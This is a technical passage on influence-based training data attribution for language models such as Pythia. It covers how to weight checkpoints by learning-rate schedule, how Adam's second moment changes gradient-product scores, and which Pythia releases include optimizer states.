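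Changes in a model's predictions follow a different pattern from changes in its weights. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) measures the KL divergence between the predictions of consecutive Pythia checkpoints. The divergence was much larger during warmup than later, even though many of the warmup intervals are very short. After step 10,000 it stayed within a narrow range, while the weight changes kept shrinking. I would trust the compression ratios to identify suspect intervals, but measuring the gradient error requires computing gradients inside an interval, as Nishida and colleagues did when they replayed parts of a run.

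### Other open training runs

A 1,000-step interval is common in open releases, but it can stand for very different amounts of data:

| Run | Tokens per step | Steps per interval | Tokens per interval | Share of the run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia | 2.1 million | 1,000 | 2.1 billion | 0.7% |
| Olmo 3 7B, first stage | 4.2 million | 1,000 | 4.2 billion | 0.07% |
| Open-GPT2 | 0.5 million | 1,000 (late in the run) | 0.5 billion | 0.25% |

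Olmo 3 7B has 7 billion weights. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives its batch size, and *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) lists step 1,413,814 as the end of its first training stage. Open-GPT2 is a set of openly trained copies of GPT-2. According to *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025), they were trained for 400,000 steps, with early checkpoints at steps 10, 20 and 40.

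Other open models have checkpoints much farther apart. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) puts the spacing for Apertus-8B at roughly 210 billion tokens, which is about 100 times Pythia's spacing and more than two-thirds of a whole Pythia training run.

The number of tokens per interval determines how much data each checkpoint has to represent. How far the weights move depends more on the number and size of the steps, so Olmo 3's intervals don't necessarily have twice the displacement error of Pythia's, even though they contain twice as much text. Using all of Olmo 3's checkpoints would also take much more compute, because its first stage alone has over 1,400 intervals and the score would need a gradient for each.

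Pythia's main advantage over Olmo 3 is its closely spaced checkpoints at the start of training. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) studies induction heads, parts of a language model that help it continue a pattern it has already seen in the text. They typically form between 64 million and 3 billion tokens into training. In Pythia, this period runs from about step 30 to step 1,430 and contains six checkpoints. In Olmo 3 7B, it ends before the checkpoint at step 1,000, so a coarse sum would have to represent the whole period with either the untrained model or one that already has induction heads.

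## How should warmup and learning-rate decay be counted?

The error analysis above assumed a constant learning rate. Pythia's learning rate climbs from zero to its peak in the first 1% of training and then falls to a tenth of the peak, so the same gradient produces a much smaller parameter update at step 100 than at step 10,000. The checkpoint intervals also range from 1 to 1,000 steps. The interval weight, which multiplies each checkpoint's gradient product, has to account for both the learning rate and the interval length.

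### Adding up the learning rates

An all-checkpoint score treats an example as if training could have used it at any step. Suppose training had used $z$ at every one of the $T$ steps. Under SGD, and without the factor $1/b$, the dense sum would be $\sum_t \eta_t p_t$. Now group the steps by checkpoint interval, write $I_i$ for the steps in interval $i$, and replace every gradient product in the interval with the one at its checkpoint, $p_i$:

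$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\eta_t\,p_t\;\approx\;\sum_i\Big(\sum_{t\in I_i}\eta_t\Big)p_i=\sum_i W_i\,p_i$$

The right interval weight $W_i$ is therefore the sum of the learning rates of the steps in the interval. This sum accounts for the learning rates exactly, and the only approximation is treating the gradient product as constant within the interval.

The same weights apply to an example that training uses once, at a random step. Each step is equally likely, so the expected score is $\frac1T\sum_t\eta_t p_t$, which is the same sum divided by $T$. Longer intervals get more weight because training is more likely to use the example during them, and intervals with higher learning rates get more weight because each use moves the model further.

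The TracInCP formula omits the number of steps between checkpoints because Garima and colleagues assumed that checkpoints are evenly spaced and that the learning rate is constant between them. Neither assumption holds for Pythia.

### Pythia's schedule

EleutherAI's configuration file for the 1-billion-weight model trained on the deduplicated Pile sets the warmup to 0.01. This is a fraction of the 143,000 steps, which gives the 1,430 warmup steps that Wang and colleagues report. The file also specifies a cosine decay over the rest of the run, down to a tenth of the peak. As a fraction of the peak, the learning rate at step $t$ is

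$$\frac{\eta_t}{\eta_{\text{peak}}}=\begin{cases}\dfrac{t}{1430} & t\le 1430\\[2ex] 0.1+0.45\left[1+\cos\left(\pi\,\dfrac{t-1430}{141570}\right)\right] & t>1430\end{cases}$$

where 141,570 is the number of steps after warmup. The cosine makes the rate fall slowly at first, fastest in the middle of the run, and slowly again at the end. Some of the resulting interval weights, in units of the peak rate, are:

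| Interval | Steps | Rate at the start | Mean rate | Sum of rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 256 to 512 | 256 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 69 |
| 512 to 1,000 | 488 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 258 |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 935 |
| 2,000 to 3,000 | 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1,000 |
| 72,000 to 73,000 | 1,000 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 547 |
| 142,000 to 143,000 | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 100 |

The interval from step 1,000 to step 2,000 needs the most care. The learning rate starts at 70% of its peak, reaches the peak at step 1,430 and stays there, so its mean over the interval is about 94% of the peak. After that, the rate changes by at most about 1% of the peak per interval. As a fraction of its current value, it changes fastest around step 115,000, by about 3% per interval, so during decay it makes little difference which step in an interval the rate is taken from.

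The learning rates at all steps of the run add up to about 78,600 times the peak rate. Warmup accounts for about 0.9% of that total and the first 512 steps for about 0.1%. The sum reaches half of that total by about step 42,500, less than a third of the way through the run, and the last fifth of the run adds less than 5%.

The peak learning rate is less certain than the shape of the schedule. For the 1-billion-parameter model, Biderman and colleagues list 0.0003, but the configuration file has 0.00025. A wrong peak scales each checkpoint's weight by the same factor, so it doesn't change how documents rank within one model. It does affect comparisons of raw scores with measured losses or across models, since the listed peaks range from 0.001 for the smallest model to 0.00012 for the largest.

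The older v0 release of Pythia needs its own learning-rate weights because, according to Biderman and colleagues, the learning rate of its two largest models decayed to zero instead of to 10% of the peak. For those models, the mean rate over the last 1,000 steps is about 0.004% of the peak, so the last interval gets almost no weight.

Some data-selection methods begin with "warmup training", a short preliminary run on a small sample of the candidate data, and use its checkpoints to compute the gradients for scoring the rest of the data. This is different from learning-rate warmup. The preliminary run has its own learning-rate schedule, which may include learning-rate warmup, and the interval weights should come from that schedule.

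### Three shortcuts

In practice people often use something simpler than the sum of the rates. The table compares the shares of the total weight that different parts of Pythia's run would get, using the checkpoint at the start of each interval:

| Part of the run | Checkpoints | Sum of rates | Rate × steps | Rate only | Equal weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steps 0 to 512 | 10 | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.45% | 6.5% |
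| Steps 512 to 1,000 | 1 | 0.33% | 0.22% | 0.45% | 0.65% |
| Steps 1,000 to 2,000 | 1 | 1.19% | 0.89% | 0.88% | 0.65% |
| Steps 2,000 to 143,000 | 141 | 98.4% | 98.8% | 98.2% | 92.2% |

**Rate times steps.** Yu and colleagues multiply the logged learning rate at each of their eight checkpoints by the number of steps that the checkpoint represents. For Pythia this works well during decay but not during warmup. In an interval that starts at step $t$ and ends at step $2t$, the rate at the start is only about two-thirds of the mean, so the weight is a third too small. From step 1,000 to 2,000 it is 25% too small. The effect on a typical total score should be slight, because all the intervals before step 2,000 together carry less than 2% of the weight. Still, anyone who knows the schedule can compute the exact sum in a few lines of code. (For SOURCE, another attribution method in their comparison,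 Yu and colleagues do use the mean rate over each segment of training.)

Captum, a software library for explaining the outputs of neural networks, has a version of TracInCP that weights each checkpoint by its learning rate alone, if the checkpoint file contains it. Because this ignores the number of steps, a checkpoint that stands for one step counts as much as one that stands for 1,000 steps at the same rate. Pythia's checkpoint at step 1, for example, gets 1,000 times too much weight relative to the one at step 2,000. Pythia's warmup limits the effect of this error, since the early rates are so low that the first ten checkpoints get only 0.45% of the total weight. With a constant learning rate, they would get 6.5%, the same as under equal weights.

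The learning rate at a checkpoint can also be a poor choice of weight when the intervals are equally long. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* reports an experiment with checkpoints every four epochs and a learning rate that falls linearly to zero over 20 epochs. The rate at the last checkpoint is zero, so weighting each checkpoint by its rate would exclude the last one from the score. The researchers instead base the weights on the schedule over each interval. Using the mean rate over each interval gives weights in the ratio 9:7:5:3:1, with 4% of the total on the last checkpoint.

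**Equal weights.** *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) sums gradient products from three checkpoints without weighting them by learning rate. The method picks checkpoints where validation loss has fallen substantially, so they don't represent training intervals of any particular length. Its scores are easier to interpret as the effects of hypothetical equal-sized steps than as an estimate of the dense sum.

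Weighting all of Pythia's checkpoints equally would give the first 512 steps 56 times their proper share. The scores would depend noticeably on the gradients of a model that has barely begun to learn. If gradients are also larger early in training, as they were in the one-weight model, the distortion would be even greater.

### The rate for a single visit

An own-interval score needs no sum. Its weight is $\eta_t$, the learning rate at the step that used the example. Nishida and colleagues use this rate in their related measure. For the fifty-millionth sequence, used in the step after step 48,828, the rate was 77.3% of the peak. The rate at the step 48,000 checkpoint was 78.0% of the peak, so using it instead would change the score by less than 1%. For a sequence used at step 1,400, the rate was 98% of the peak at that step but 70% at the checkpoint, so using the checkpoint's rate would make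 the score 29% too small.

Multiplying an own-interval score by the number of steps in the interval would be a mistake, because a sequence from a 1,000-step interval would then count about twice as much as one from the 488-step interval before it, even if their gradient products and learning rates were the same.

A document that appears twice in the deduplicated data needs a separate learning rate for each visit. If the visits are at steps 20,000 and 118,700, the rates are 96% and 16% of the peak. If the gradient products were equal, the first visit would contribute about six times as much to the score as the second.

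### Why equal weights worked on CIFAR-10

Garima and colleagues report that weighting checkpoints equally gave results similar to weighting them by learning rate, and they take this as support for ignoring the learning rate to simplify the implementation. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 after changing the labels of 10% of the training images, then ranked the images by self-influence and counted how many mislabelled ones appeared near the top.

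Training lasted 270 epochs, and the score used nine checkpoints, one every 30 epochs. The learning rate was 0.1 after a 15-epoch warmup and fell tenfold at epochs 90, 180 and 240. Weighting checkpoints by learning rate therefore gives the first three about 90% of the total weight and the last three less than 1%, while equal weighting gives each group of three a third.

This probably made so little difference because the network eventually classified 99.6% of its training images according to their labels, including the wrong labels. Well-fitted examples have very small gradients, so the late checkpoints probably added little to the scores even at full weight.

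In pretraining, by contrast, a language model that sees most of its data once never fits it this closely, so its gradients do not fade in the same way. For Pythia, equal weights would raise the share of the last fifth of the run from under 5% to about 18%, and the gradient products there may well be large enough to change the ranking.

The CIFAR-10 test was also easy for equal weights in other ways. Its checkpoints were evenly spaced and began at epoch 30, after warmup, so it did not test equal weights on anything like Pythia's early checkpoints. It also used self-influence, which is the squared length of a gradient, so every checkpoint's contribution is positive. Reweighting therefore cannot change the sign of a self-influence score, though it can change the sign of a score between different examples. In the toy model from the beginning, example A's score is larger in size than B's with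 learning-rate weights (0.45 against −0.3) but smaller with equal weights (4 against −5).

The count of mislabelled images could also stay the same while the images changed. Garima and colleagues found more mislabelled deer and frogs near the top of the ranking at epoch 30, and more trucks at epoch 150. That may not matter for finding labelling errors in bulk, but it would matter a great deal to someone who wants to know which documents influenced one answer.

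### Errors that remain with the right weights

Correct interval weights do not reduce the displacement error. In the one-weight model, the interval weights were exact, but the coarsest rectangle estimates were still off by more than a factor of two.

In Pythia this error is probably largest around step 1,000, when the weights are still changing quickly. Multiplying the gradient product at step 1,000 by 935 instead of 699 corrects for the learning rate, but not for how the product changed over the next 1,000 steps.

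Warmup's small total weight limits the harm, unless early gradients are unusually large. For the first 512 steps to supply a tenth of a score, their gradient products would have to be about 95 times as large as those in the rest of the run. Because a dot product multiplies two gradients, it would be enough for both to be about ten times as large. Comparing gradient norms at a few early and late checkpoints would show whether this is a concern for a particular test example.

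Late checkpoints have the opposite problem, because each of the last few intervals gets about a tenth of the weight of an interval near the peak learning rate, however well the training and test gradients match there. This weighting is correct for estimating what happened in an SGD run, since small learning rates produce small parameter updates. However, the developers chose the decay schedule, and it carries no information about the documents. Weighting by the schedule favours gradients from tens of thousands of steps before the end of training, even when the question is which documents would help the finished model. Equal weights on a few late checkpoints would suit that question better, although the result would no longer estimate what happened in the run.

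The schedule may also misstate the size of the steps. EleutherAI's configuration file sets gradient clipping to 1.0, which means that training shrinks any batch gradient longer than 1 to a length of 1. Under SGD, clipping a gradient of length 4 would have the same effect as cutting the learning rate to a quarter for that step. The correct interval weight would then be

$$W_i=\sum_{t\in I_i}\eta_t\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{1}{\|G_t\|}\right)$$

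where $\|G_t\|$ is the length of the batch gradient at step $t$. Computing this requires a record of the gradient lengths at every step, which the checkpoints and the learning-rate schedule do not provide. Pythia's optimizer was Adam, which rescales each coordinate of the gradient as well, so the effect of clipping on its steps is less direct.

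## How does Adam change the score, and can its state be recovered from a release?

The plain TracIn product assumes SGD, but EleutherAI trained Pythia with Adam, so the product estimates the effect of SGD updates rather than the actual Adam updates. Correcting the product for Adam requires one extra number per weight, which public releases usually omit.

### Adam and AdamW

Kingma and Ba introduced Adam in 2014. For each weight, Adam keeps a first moment $m$, which is a running average of recent gradients, and a second moment $v$, a running average of their squares. If $G_t$ is the batch gradient at step $t$, the update is

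$$m_t=m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)\,(G_t-m_{t-1}),\qquad v_t=v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)\,(G_t^2-v_{t-1}),$$

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta_t\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\varepsilon}.$$

Adam does all of this separately for each weight. The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, both between 0 and 1, set how slowly old gradients fade from the averages. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small early in training. To correct for this, Adam divides the first moment by $1-\beta_1^{t+1}$ and the second by $1-\beta_2^{t+1}$. The hats mark the corrected values. The tiny constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero.

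Dividing by $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ is called preconditioning. It evens out the step sizes, so a weight whose gradients are usually around 10 moves about as far per step as one whose gradients are usually around 0.01, if their gradients are equally consistent in sign.

AdamW, which Loshchilov and Hutter proposed in 2017, also shrinks every weight a little at each step by subtracting $\eta_t\lambda w_t$, where $\lambda$ is the weight decay. This shrinkage doesn't depend on the examples in the batch, so it can't be attributed to any of them. To check whether the scores add up to the measured fall in the test loss, one should therefore first subtract from that fall the part due to weight decay, about $\eta_t\lambda\,w_t\cdot g_t(z')$ per step.

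### The preconditioned product

Putting Adam's step into the first-order formula gives

$$\text{fall in the loss on }z'\text{ at step }t\;\approx\;\eta_t\sum_j g_{t,j}(z')\,\frac{\hat m_{t,j}}{\sqrt{\hat v_{t,j}}+\varepsilon},$$

where $j$ runs over the weights. The first moment mixes gradients from many batches, so this isn't yet a score for one example. The gradient of $z$ enters the first moment at step $t$ with a weight of $(1-\beta_1)/b$, and $k$ steps later it still has $\beta_1^k$ of that weight. Added up over all later steps, these weights come to $1/b$. If the learning rate, the second moment and the test gradient hardly change while this happens, the total contribution of the visit is

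$$\text{preconditioned score}=\frac{\eta_t}{b}\sum_j\frac{g_{t,j}(z)\,g_{t,j}(z')}{\sqrt{\hat v_{t,j}}+\varepsilon}.$$

This is the TracIn term with each weight's gradient product divided by the square root of that weight's second moment. *OptiSelect* (Fan, Abdollahpoorrostam and Jaggi, 2026) uses the same rescaled gradient to choose training examples for AdamW, and penalizes examples that duplicate each other's effect.

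The division can reverse a ranking. Take a model with two weights, a test example and two training examples:

| | First weight | Second weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test gradient | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient of A | 10 | 0 |
| Gradient of B | 0 | 1 |
| Root second moment | 10 | 0.5 |

The plain products are 10 for A and 1 for B. After preconditioning, A gets 10/10 = 1 and B gets 1/0.5 = 2. Adam scales down A's gradient because gradients that large are normal for the first weight. B's gradient is twice the usual size for its weight.

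Preconditioning also changes how much early training counts. If early gradients were ten times as large as later ones, Pythia's first 512 steps would supply about 10% of an all-checkpoint score computed with plain products. Under Adam, the root second moments would also be about ten times as large, so the early preconditioned products would be only ten times as large as later ones, rather than a hundred, and the early steps would supply about 1% of the score.

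### What the preconditioned score leaves out

The score assigns an example's whole effect to one moment, but momentum spreads that effect over many steps. With $\beta_1=0.9$, only a tenth of the example's contribution reaches the weights at its own step, and about 35% is still to come after ten updates. Measuring the test loss just before and after the step would miss most of the example's direct effect and include delayed contributions from earlier batches. When checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, this delay is small compared with the distance to the checkpoint.

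The example also changes the second moment, which alters the size of later steps. The extreme case is Adam's first step, where bias correction gives $\hat m_0=G_0$ and $\sqrt{\hat v_0}=|G_0|$, so each weight moves by almost exactly the learning rate, however large its gradient is. A single example makes a difference to that step only if it flips the sign of a weight's batch gradient.

Later in training the effect is partial. Suppose an example adds a small amount $\delta$ to the batch gradient of one weight, and both moments are otherwise steady. Following $\delta$ through both averages and adding up all later steps gives, to first order, a total change in that weight's movement of

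$$\eta\,\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{v}}\left(1-\frac{m\,G_t}{v}\right).$$

The preconditioned score keeps the 1 in the bracket and drops the fraction. When gradients are mostly noise, $mG_t$ is usually small compared with $v$, so dropping the fraction causes little error. When successive batches push the weight in the same direction, the example moves the weight further but also makes Adam shorten its steps, and the two effects partly cancel. For example, if $m$ and $G_t$ are both 6 and $\sqrt v$ is 10, the bracket is 0.64, so the preconditioned score overstates that weight's contribution by 56%.

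Pythia's gradient clipping also complicates the score. If clipping shrank all recent batch gradients by the same factor, the root second moment would shrink by that factor too, and Adam's steps would stay the same. But if clipping cut only one batch gradient to a quarter of its size, a score that uses unclipped gradients would be four times too large for the examples in that batch, as it would be under SGD.

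### A memory of a few dozen steps

EleutherAI's configuration files for Pythia set $\beta_1=0.9$ and $\beta_2=0.95$. A gradient's weight therefore halves about every 7 steps in the first moment and about every 14 in the second. The last 44 steps account for 99% of the weight in the first moment, and the last 90 do so in the second.

With Pythia's $\beta_2$ of 0.95, a gradient's weight in the second moment falls to $0.95^{1000}$, or about $5\times10^{-23}$, of its initial value over a 1,000-step checkpoint interval. With a $\beta_2$ of 0.999, a common default, it would fall to 37%. When Pythia's training reached the fifty-millionth sequence, 828 steps after the nearest earlier checkpoint, Adam had effectively replaced the averages it held at that checkpoint.

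The old second moment can still be useful, because it measures the typical size of a weight's gradients, which may change slowly. Even if a weight's batch gradients were independent draws from a fixed bell curve centred on zero, noise would make its root second moment fluctuate by about 11%. These errors differ from weight to weight, so they should mostly average out over millions of weights. A steady drift in gradient sizes would not average out, but comparing the saved second moments at two neighbouring checkpoints would give a rough idea of the drift between them.

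The old first moment is much less useful, and the preconditioned score doesn't need it. It is the average direction of a few dozen batches. That average is probably mostly noise, and it is a poor predictor of the direction 800 steps later.

### Corrections in published methods

Fan and colleagues name two earlier methods, LESS and TrackStar, that correct influence scores for Adam's second moment. The two methods make this correction differently, and both also normalize the gradients.

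Xia, Malladi and colleagues designed LESS in 2024 to select data for instruction tuning. At each checkpoint $i$ of a short preliminary run, LESS computes the step that Adam would take if the candidate example were the whole next batch, and compares its direction with the test gradient:

$$\text{LESS}(z,z')=\sum_i\bar\eta_i\,\cos\!\big(g_i(z'),\,\Gamma_i(z)\big),\qquad \Gamma_i(z)=\frac{\hat m_i(z)}{\sqrt{\hat v_i(z)}+\varepsilon}.$$

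Here $\hat m_i(z)$ and $\hat v_i(z)$ are the two moments after an update with $z$'s gradient alone, and $\bar\eta_i$ is the mean learning rate of the epoch. The cosine is the dot product divided by the norms of both vectors, so it depends only on their directions. Xia and colleagues normalize this way because short texts tend to have larger gradient norms and would otherwise outrank long texts.

The cosine is a reasonable choice for selecting data, but it discards length, which an estimate of the loss change needs. An example with a gradient a hundred times longer moved the model further. The leftover momentum in $\Gamma_i(z)$ also matters more under a cosine, because it changes each candidate's direction by a different amount. In a plain dot product with a fixed second moment, it would add the same amount to every candidate's score and leave the ranking unchanged.

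On Pythia, LESS's formula could also understate an example's contribution, because it adds the gradient of a single sequence to second moments that Adam built from batch gradients, each an average over 1,024 sequences. For a weight where the sequences mostly disagree, the gradient of a single sequence is typically about 32 times as large as the batch gradient. With $\beta_2=0.95$, adding it makes the square root of the second moment about 7 times larger, and dividing by that root shrinks the example's contribution sevenfold. With $\beta_2=0.999$, the root would grow by only about 40%. In the real run, the example was one of 1,024 in its batch and barely changed the second moment, so leaving the second moment fixed is safer for Pythia.

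TrackStar, the method in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal et al., 2025), divides both the training gradient and the test gradient by the root second moment, so the product for each weight is divided by the second moment itself. It then also corrects for correlations between gradients and scales both vectors to length 1. Dividing the test gradient has no counterpart in Adam's update, which rescales only the training gradient. This extra division acts more like a rough correction for curvature, and it further reduces the influence of weights with large gradients.

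With the two-weight example, the scores come out as follows (ignoring leftover momentum in LESS and the correlation correction in TrackStar, and holding the second moment fixed):

| Score | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain TracIn product | 10 | 1 |
| Preconditioned product | 1 | 2 |
| Cosine, as in LESS | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Both gradients divided and normalized, as in TrackStar | 0.05 | 1.00 |

All but the first of these use the second moment, but B matters twice as much as A, equally, or twenty times as much depending on which one is used. Only the preconditioned product estimates how much each example changed the test loss.

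*In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes another correction, which is applied during training. It extends the in-run scoring method, which originally assumed SGD, by multiplying the test gradient by the Adam update that each example would produce from the current optimizer state. The fast version of the original method relies on updates that are linear in the gradient, which Adam's are not. The paper therefore replaces the factor $1/\sqrt v$ with a straight-line approximation around its previous value, which makes the update simple enough for the fast method.

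On a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, the approximate method ran at 95% of the speed of ordinary training, and its scores had a correlation of 0.98 with the exact ones. One limit is that the approximate factor turns negative if an example more than triples a weight's second moment. Like the original, the approximate method can't score a finished model such as Pythia.

### How much does matching the optimizer matter?

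Ding and colleagues compared their scores with the actual loss changes from single Adam steps. The Adam version had a Pearson correlation of 0.999 with the true changes, and the SGD version 0.84. A correlation of 0.84 would make the SGD version a fair guide to one step, though far from exact. But they also report 0.74 and 0.11 for the SGD version elsewhere, so the size of the gap is unclear.

The difference was larger in a search task. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, wrote paraphrases of training passages, and checked where the original passage ranked among about 1,000 candidates. The original ranked 7th on average with the Adam version and 150th with the SGD version. For texts that shared only a topic with the original, the average ranks were 69 and 233. Word-overlap search did better than both on the paraphrases, with an average rank of 1.4, but much worse on shared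 topics, with an average of 328.

They also retrained models on many random subsets of the data to estimate each example's value directly. The values under SGD and Adam had a correlation of only 0.06. This suggests that the optimizer affects which examples are valuable, and not just how to estimate their value. But estimates from random subsets are noisy, so two sets of estimates might disagree a good deal even with the same optimizer. Comparing the values from two Adam runs would show how much of the disagreement is due to noise.

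Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, isolated the effect of the optimizer more cleanly by comparing two versions of a method that estimates how the final model would change if one training step had left out one example. Both start with the change in the weights at that step and carry it through every later step. SGD-influence assumes that each step followed SGD. AdamW-influence also tracks the change in both of Adam's moments, which takes about three times as much compute and working memory.

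To get the true answer, they trained models with AdamW, then repeated the training with one example missing from one step and measured the final loss. For GPT-2 on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, they did this for 50 training examples. They ranked the examples by true and by estimated effect, and averaged the Spearman correlation over 256 validation texts. The other experiments had the same basic design:

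| Model and data | Learning rate | AdamW-influence | SGD-influence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.0001 | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Alpaca instructions | 0.000002 | 0.342 | 0.197 |
| Convolutional network, handwritten digits | 0.0001 | 0.511 | 0.122 |
| Fully connected network, handwritten digits | 0.0001 | 0.294 | 0.242 |

Assuming the right optimizer roughly doubled the correlation for GPT-2 and quadrupled it for the convolutional network, but made little difference for the fully connected one. When the fully connected network was trained with SGD instead, the order reversed, with SGD-influence reaching 0.939 and AdamW-influence 0.447. The advantage therefore came from matching the optimizer, not from the AdamW formula being better in general. Accuracy also depended on the learning rate and on how much training came after the example.

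These tests used data from every training step rather than from sparse checkpoints. Unlike TracIn, SGD-influence carries an example's effect forward, so 0.372 is not an estimate of TracIn's accuracy. The runs were also short. With 512 text blocks, batches of 32 and three epochs, the GPT-2 run lasted 48 steps. The longest run in the table lasted 78, less than a tenth of a typical Pythia checkpoint interval. By the stated settings, the Llama run ended 64 steps into a 100-step warmup, so its learning rate never reached the peak.

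The results still give a good reason to precondition, because assuming the wrong optimizer made the estimates substantially worse even when every weight vector was available. A TracIn sum for Pythia that used plain gradient dot products would have the same fault even with a checkpoint at every training step.

Someone who only wants to pick useful training data may not need a score that accurately describes the optimizer's steps during the run. Fan and colleagues pretrained models with Muon, an optimizer that transforms whole weight matrices, and found that selecting data with AdamW's rescaling worked better than with Muon's own transformation.

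### Which Pythia releases include the optimizer state?

EleutherAI publishes Pythia checkpoints in two forms. The widely used one contains only the weights. The other is the native format of GPT-NeoX, the library EleutherAI used for training, and it can include Adam's moments. Coverage differs between models:

- For the model with 1 billion weights, a mirrored copy of EleutherAI's *Pythia-1B GPT-NeoX Checkpoints* lists native files for all 154 checkpoints, with optimizer states in each.
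- For the 70-million-weight model, Pythia Paths gives the native checkpoint at step 1,000 as an example. It reports that the native repositories now hold many optimizer files, but that naming and coverage are inconsistent.
- For the 6.9-billion-weight model, EleutherAI's *neox-ckpt-pythia-6.9b-v1* (2023) is a native repository, but this alone doesn't guarantee that it has an optimizer state for every checkpoint.
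- For the largest model, the discussion page of EleutherAI's *neox-ckpt-pythia-12b-v1* has a thread titled "Missing files?", so it is worth checking the contents before planning around them.

An older copy of EleutherAI's project page, which Ecosyste.ms last updated in March 2025, lists optimizer states for download only at the final step of the deduplicated models. EleutherAI asked people to email for the rest because the files are large and it expected little demand for them. At 32 bits each, Adam's two moments take 8 bytes per weight, four times as much as the 16-bit weights. For the 1-billion-weight model, that is about 8 gigabytes per checkpoint, or 1.2 terabytes for all 154 checkpoints. For the 12-billion-weight model, all 154 take nearly 15 terabytes.

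A checkpoint's file list is the best guide to whether it includes the optimizer state. Optimizer files in this format have names ending in "optim_states.pt". There are usually several per checkpoint because the training software split the state across processors. A script has to reassemble the pieces and match each value to its weight before dividing any gradients.

The second moment is enough for a TracIn score, but replaying training also needs the first moment, the position in the learning-rate schedule and the state of the random number generators. Pythia Paths found the last two in the native checkpoints it sampled, but warns against assuming an exact replay until a one-step test has reproduced the original loss and weights.

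### Estimating the state from weights alone

When a release has no optimizer states, the saved weights still contain some information about the updates. Rearranging AdamW's update rule gives

$$\hat u_t=\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\varepsilon}=-\frac{w_{t+1}-w_t}{\eta_t}-\lambda w_t.$$

This displacement identity appears in *Weibull Weight-Scale Parameter Evolution under AdamW Training Dynamics* (Tiexin Ding, 2026, not the Meng Ding of the in-run method). The identity recovers Adam's update direction $\hat u_t$ exactly from the weights before and after one step, if the learning rate and weight decay are known.

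Pythia has only two pairs of checkpoints that are one step apart, steps 0 and 1 and steps 1 and 2, and neither is much use. Biderman and colleagues list a peak learning rate of 0.0002 for the 1.4-billion-weight model, and at step 1 the rate was 1/1,430 of that, or about $1.4\times10^{-7}$. Near 0.02, neighbouring values in the 16-bit format are about $1.5\times10^{-5}$ apart, a hundred times the size of the update. Rounding therefore hides nearly all of the movement, which fits the tiny difference Srinivasan Ashok found between those two files.

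For checkpoints further apart, Ding fits a cubic spline, a smooth curve through every saved value, to the path of the weights. The curve gives an estimated movement for each missing step, and the identity converts that movement into an estimated update.

To test this, Ding trained a 70-million-weight model with Pythia's architecture for 20,000 steps and kept the true optimizer states. The target was what Ding calls the alignment force, $-2\eta_t\,w_t\cdot\hat u_t$, which measures how strongly Adam's updates lengthen the full weight vector. With checkpoints 250, 500 or 1,000 steps apart, the spline recovered 92 to 94% of this force. A baseline that used two checkpoints at a time recovered 41 to 51%.

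But the alignment force is one number for a large group of weights, and it is unusually easy to recover. For any step,

$$\|w_{t+1}\|^2-\|w_t\|^2=2\,w_t\cdot(w_{t+1}-w_t)+\|w_{t+1}-w_t\|^2.$$

Adding this up over an interval makes the intermediate lengths cancel. The total alignment force is therefore the change in squared length between two checkpoints, plus a known term for weight decay, minus the squared lengths of the steps. In Ding's runs, the squared step lengths were only about 4% of the combined size of all the terms while the weights were growing. Recovering the force well is weak evidence that the spline gets the update of any single weight right, because a smooth curve can't follow weights that reverse direction every few steps.

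Even a perfect $\hat u_t$ would not determine the second moment, because $\hat u_t$ is the ratio of the first moment to the root second moment. An update of 0.5 could come from a first moment of 0.5 and a root second moment of 1, or from 5 and 10. An example with a gradient of 10 on that weight would have a preconditioned gradient of 10 in the first case and 1 in the second. Computing the preconditioned score therefore requires the root second moment itself, which weight differences don't determine.

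Adam's second moment depends on so few steps that one can rebuild it approximately at any Pythia checkpoint from the 90 batches before it. One computes each batch's gradient at the checkpoint's weights, clips and squares it, and averages the squares using Adam's exponential weights. This takes gradients for about 92,000 sequences, or 9% of the work of replaying a 1,000-step interval. A plain average over 20 batches would take less than a quarter of that computation, but the noise in each square root would be about 16% instead of 11%.

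The calculation has to use the squared gradients of full batches, because averaging the squared gradients of single sequences can give a different result. Both methods give the same root for a weight whose gradient is the same in every sequence, but the single-sequence root is about 32 times too large when the gradients mostly cancel out across sequences. This uneven error would distort the balance between weights that preconditioning is supposed to correct.

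The estimate ignores how the weights moved during those 90 steps, which matters most during warmup. The 1-billion-weight model would be good for testing the estimate, because its saved second moments give the true values at every checkpoint.

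## What have comparisons of coarse and dense sums found?

Comparing a coarse sum directly with the dense sum requires the weights at every training step, so researchers have done it only for small models or short stretches of training. Agreement ranged from moderate to very close. Other experiments measured task performance with different numbers of checkpoints, and the number often made no visible difference.

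### Handwritten digits in 2020

Garima and colleagues compared coarse and dense sums when they introduced TracIn, using a network with about 240,000 weights that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Their correlation of 0.978 between predicted and actual loss changes comes from the same setup, but it covers single steps from known starting weights, so it measures linearization error and not the effect of checkpoint spacing.

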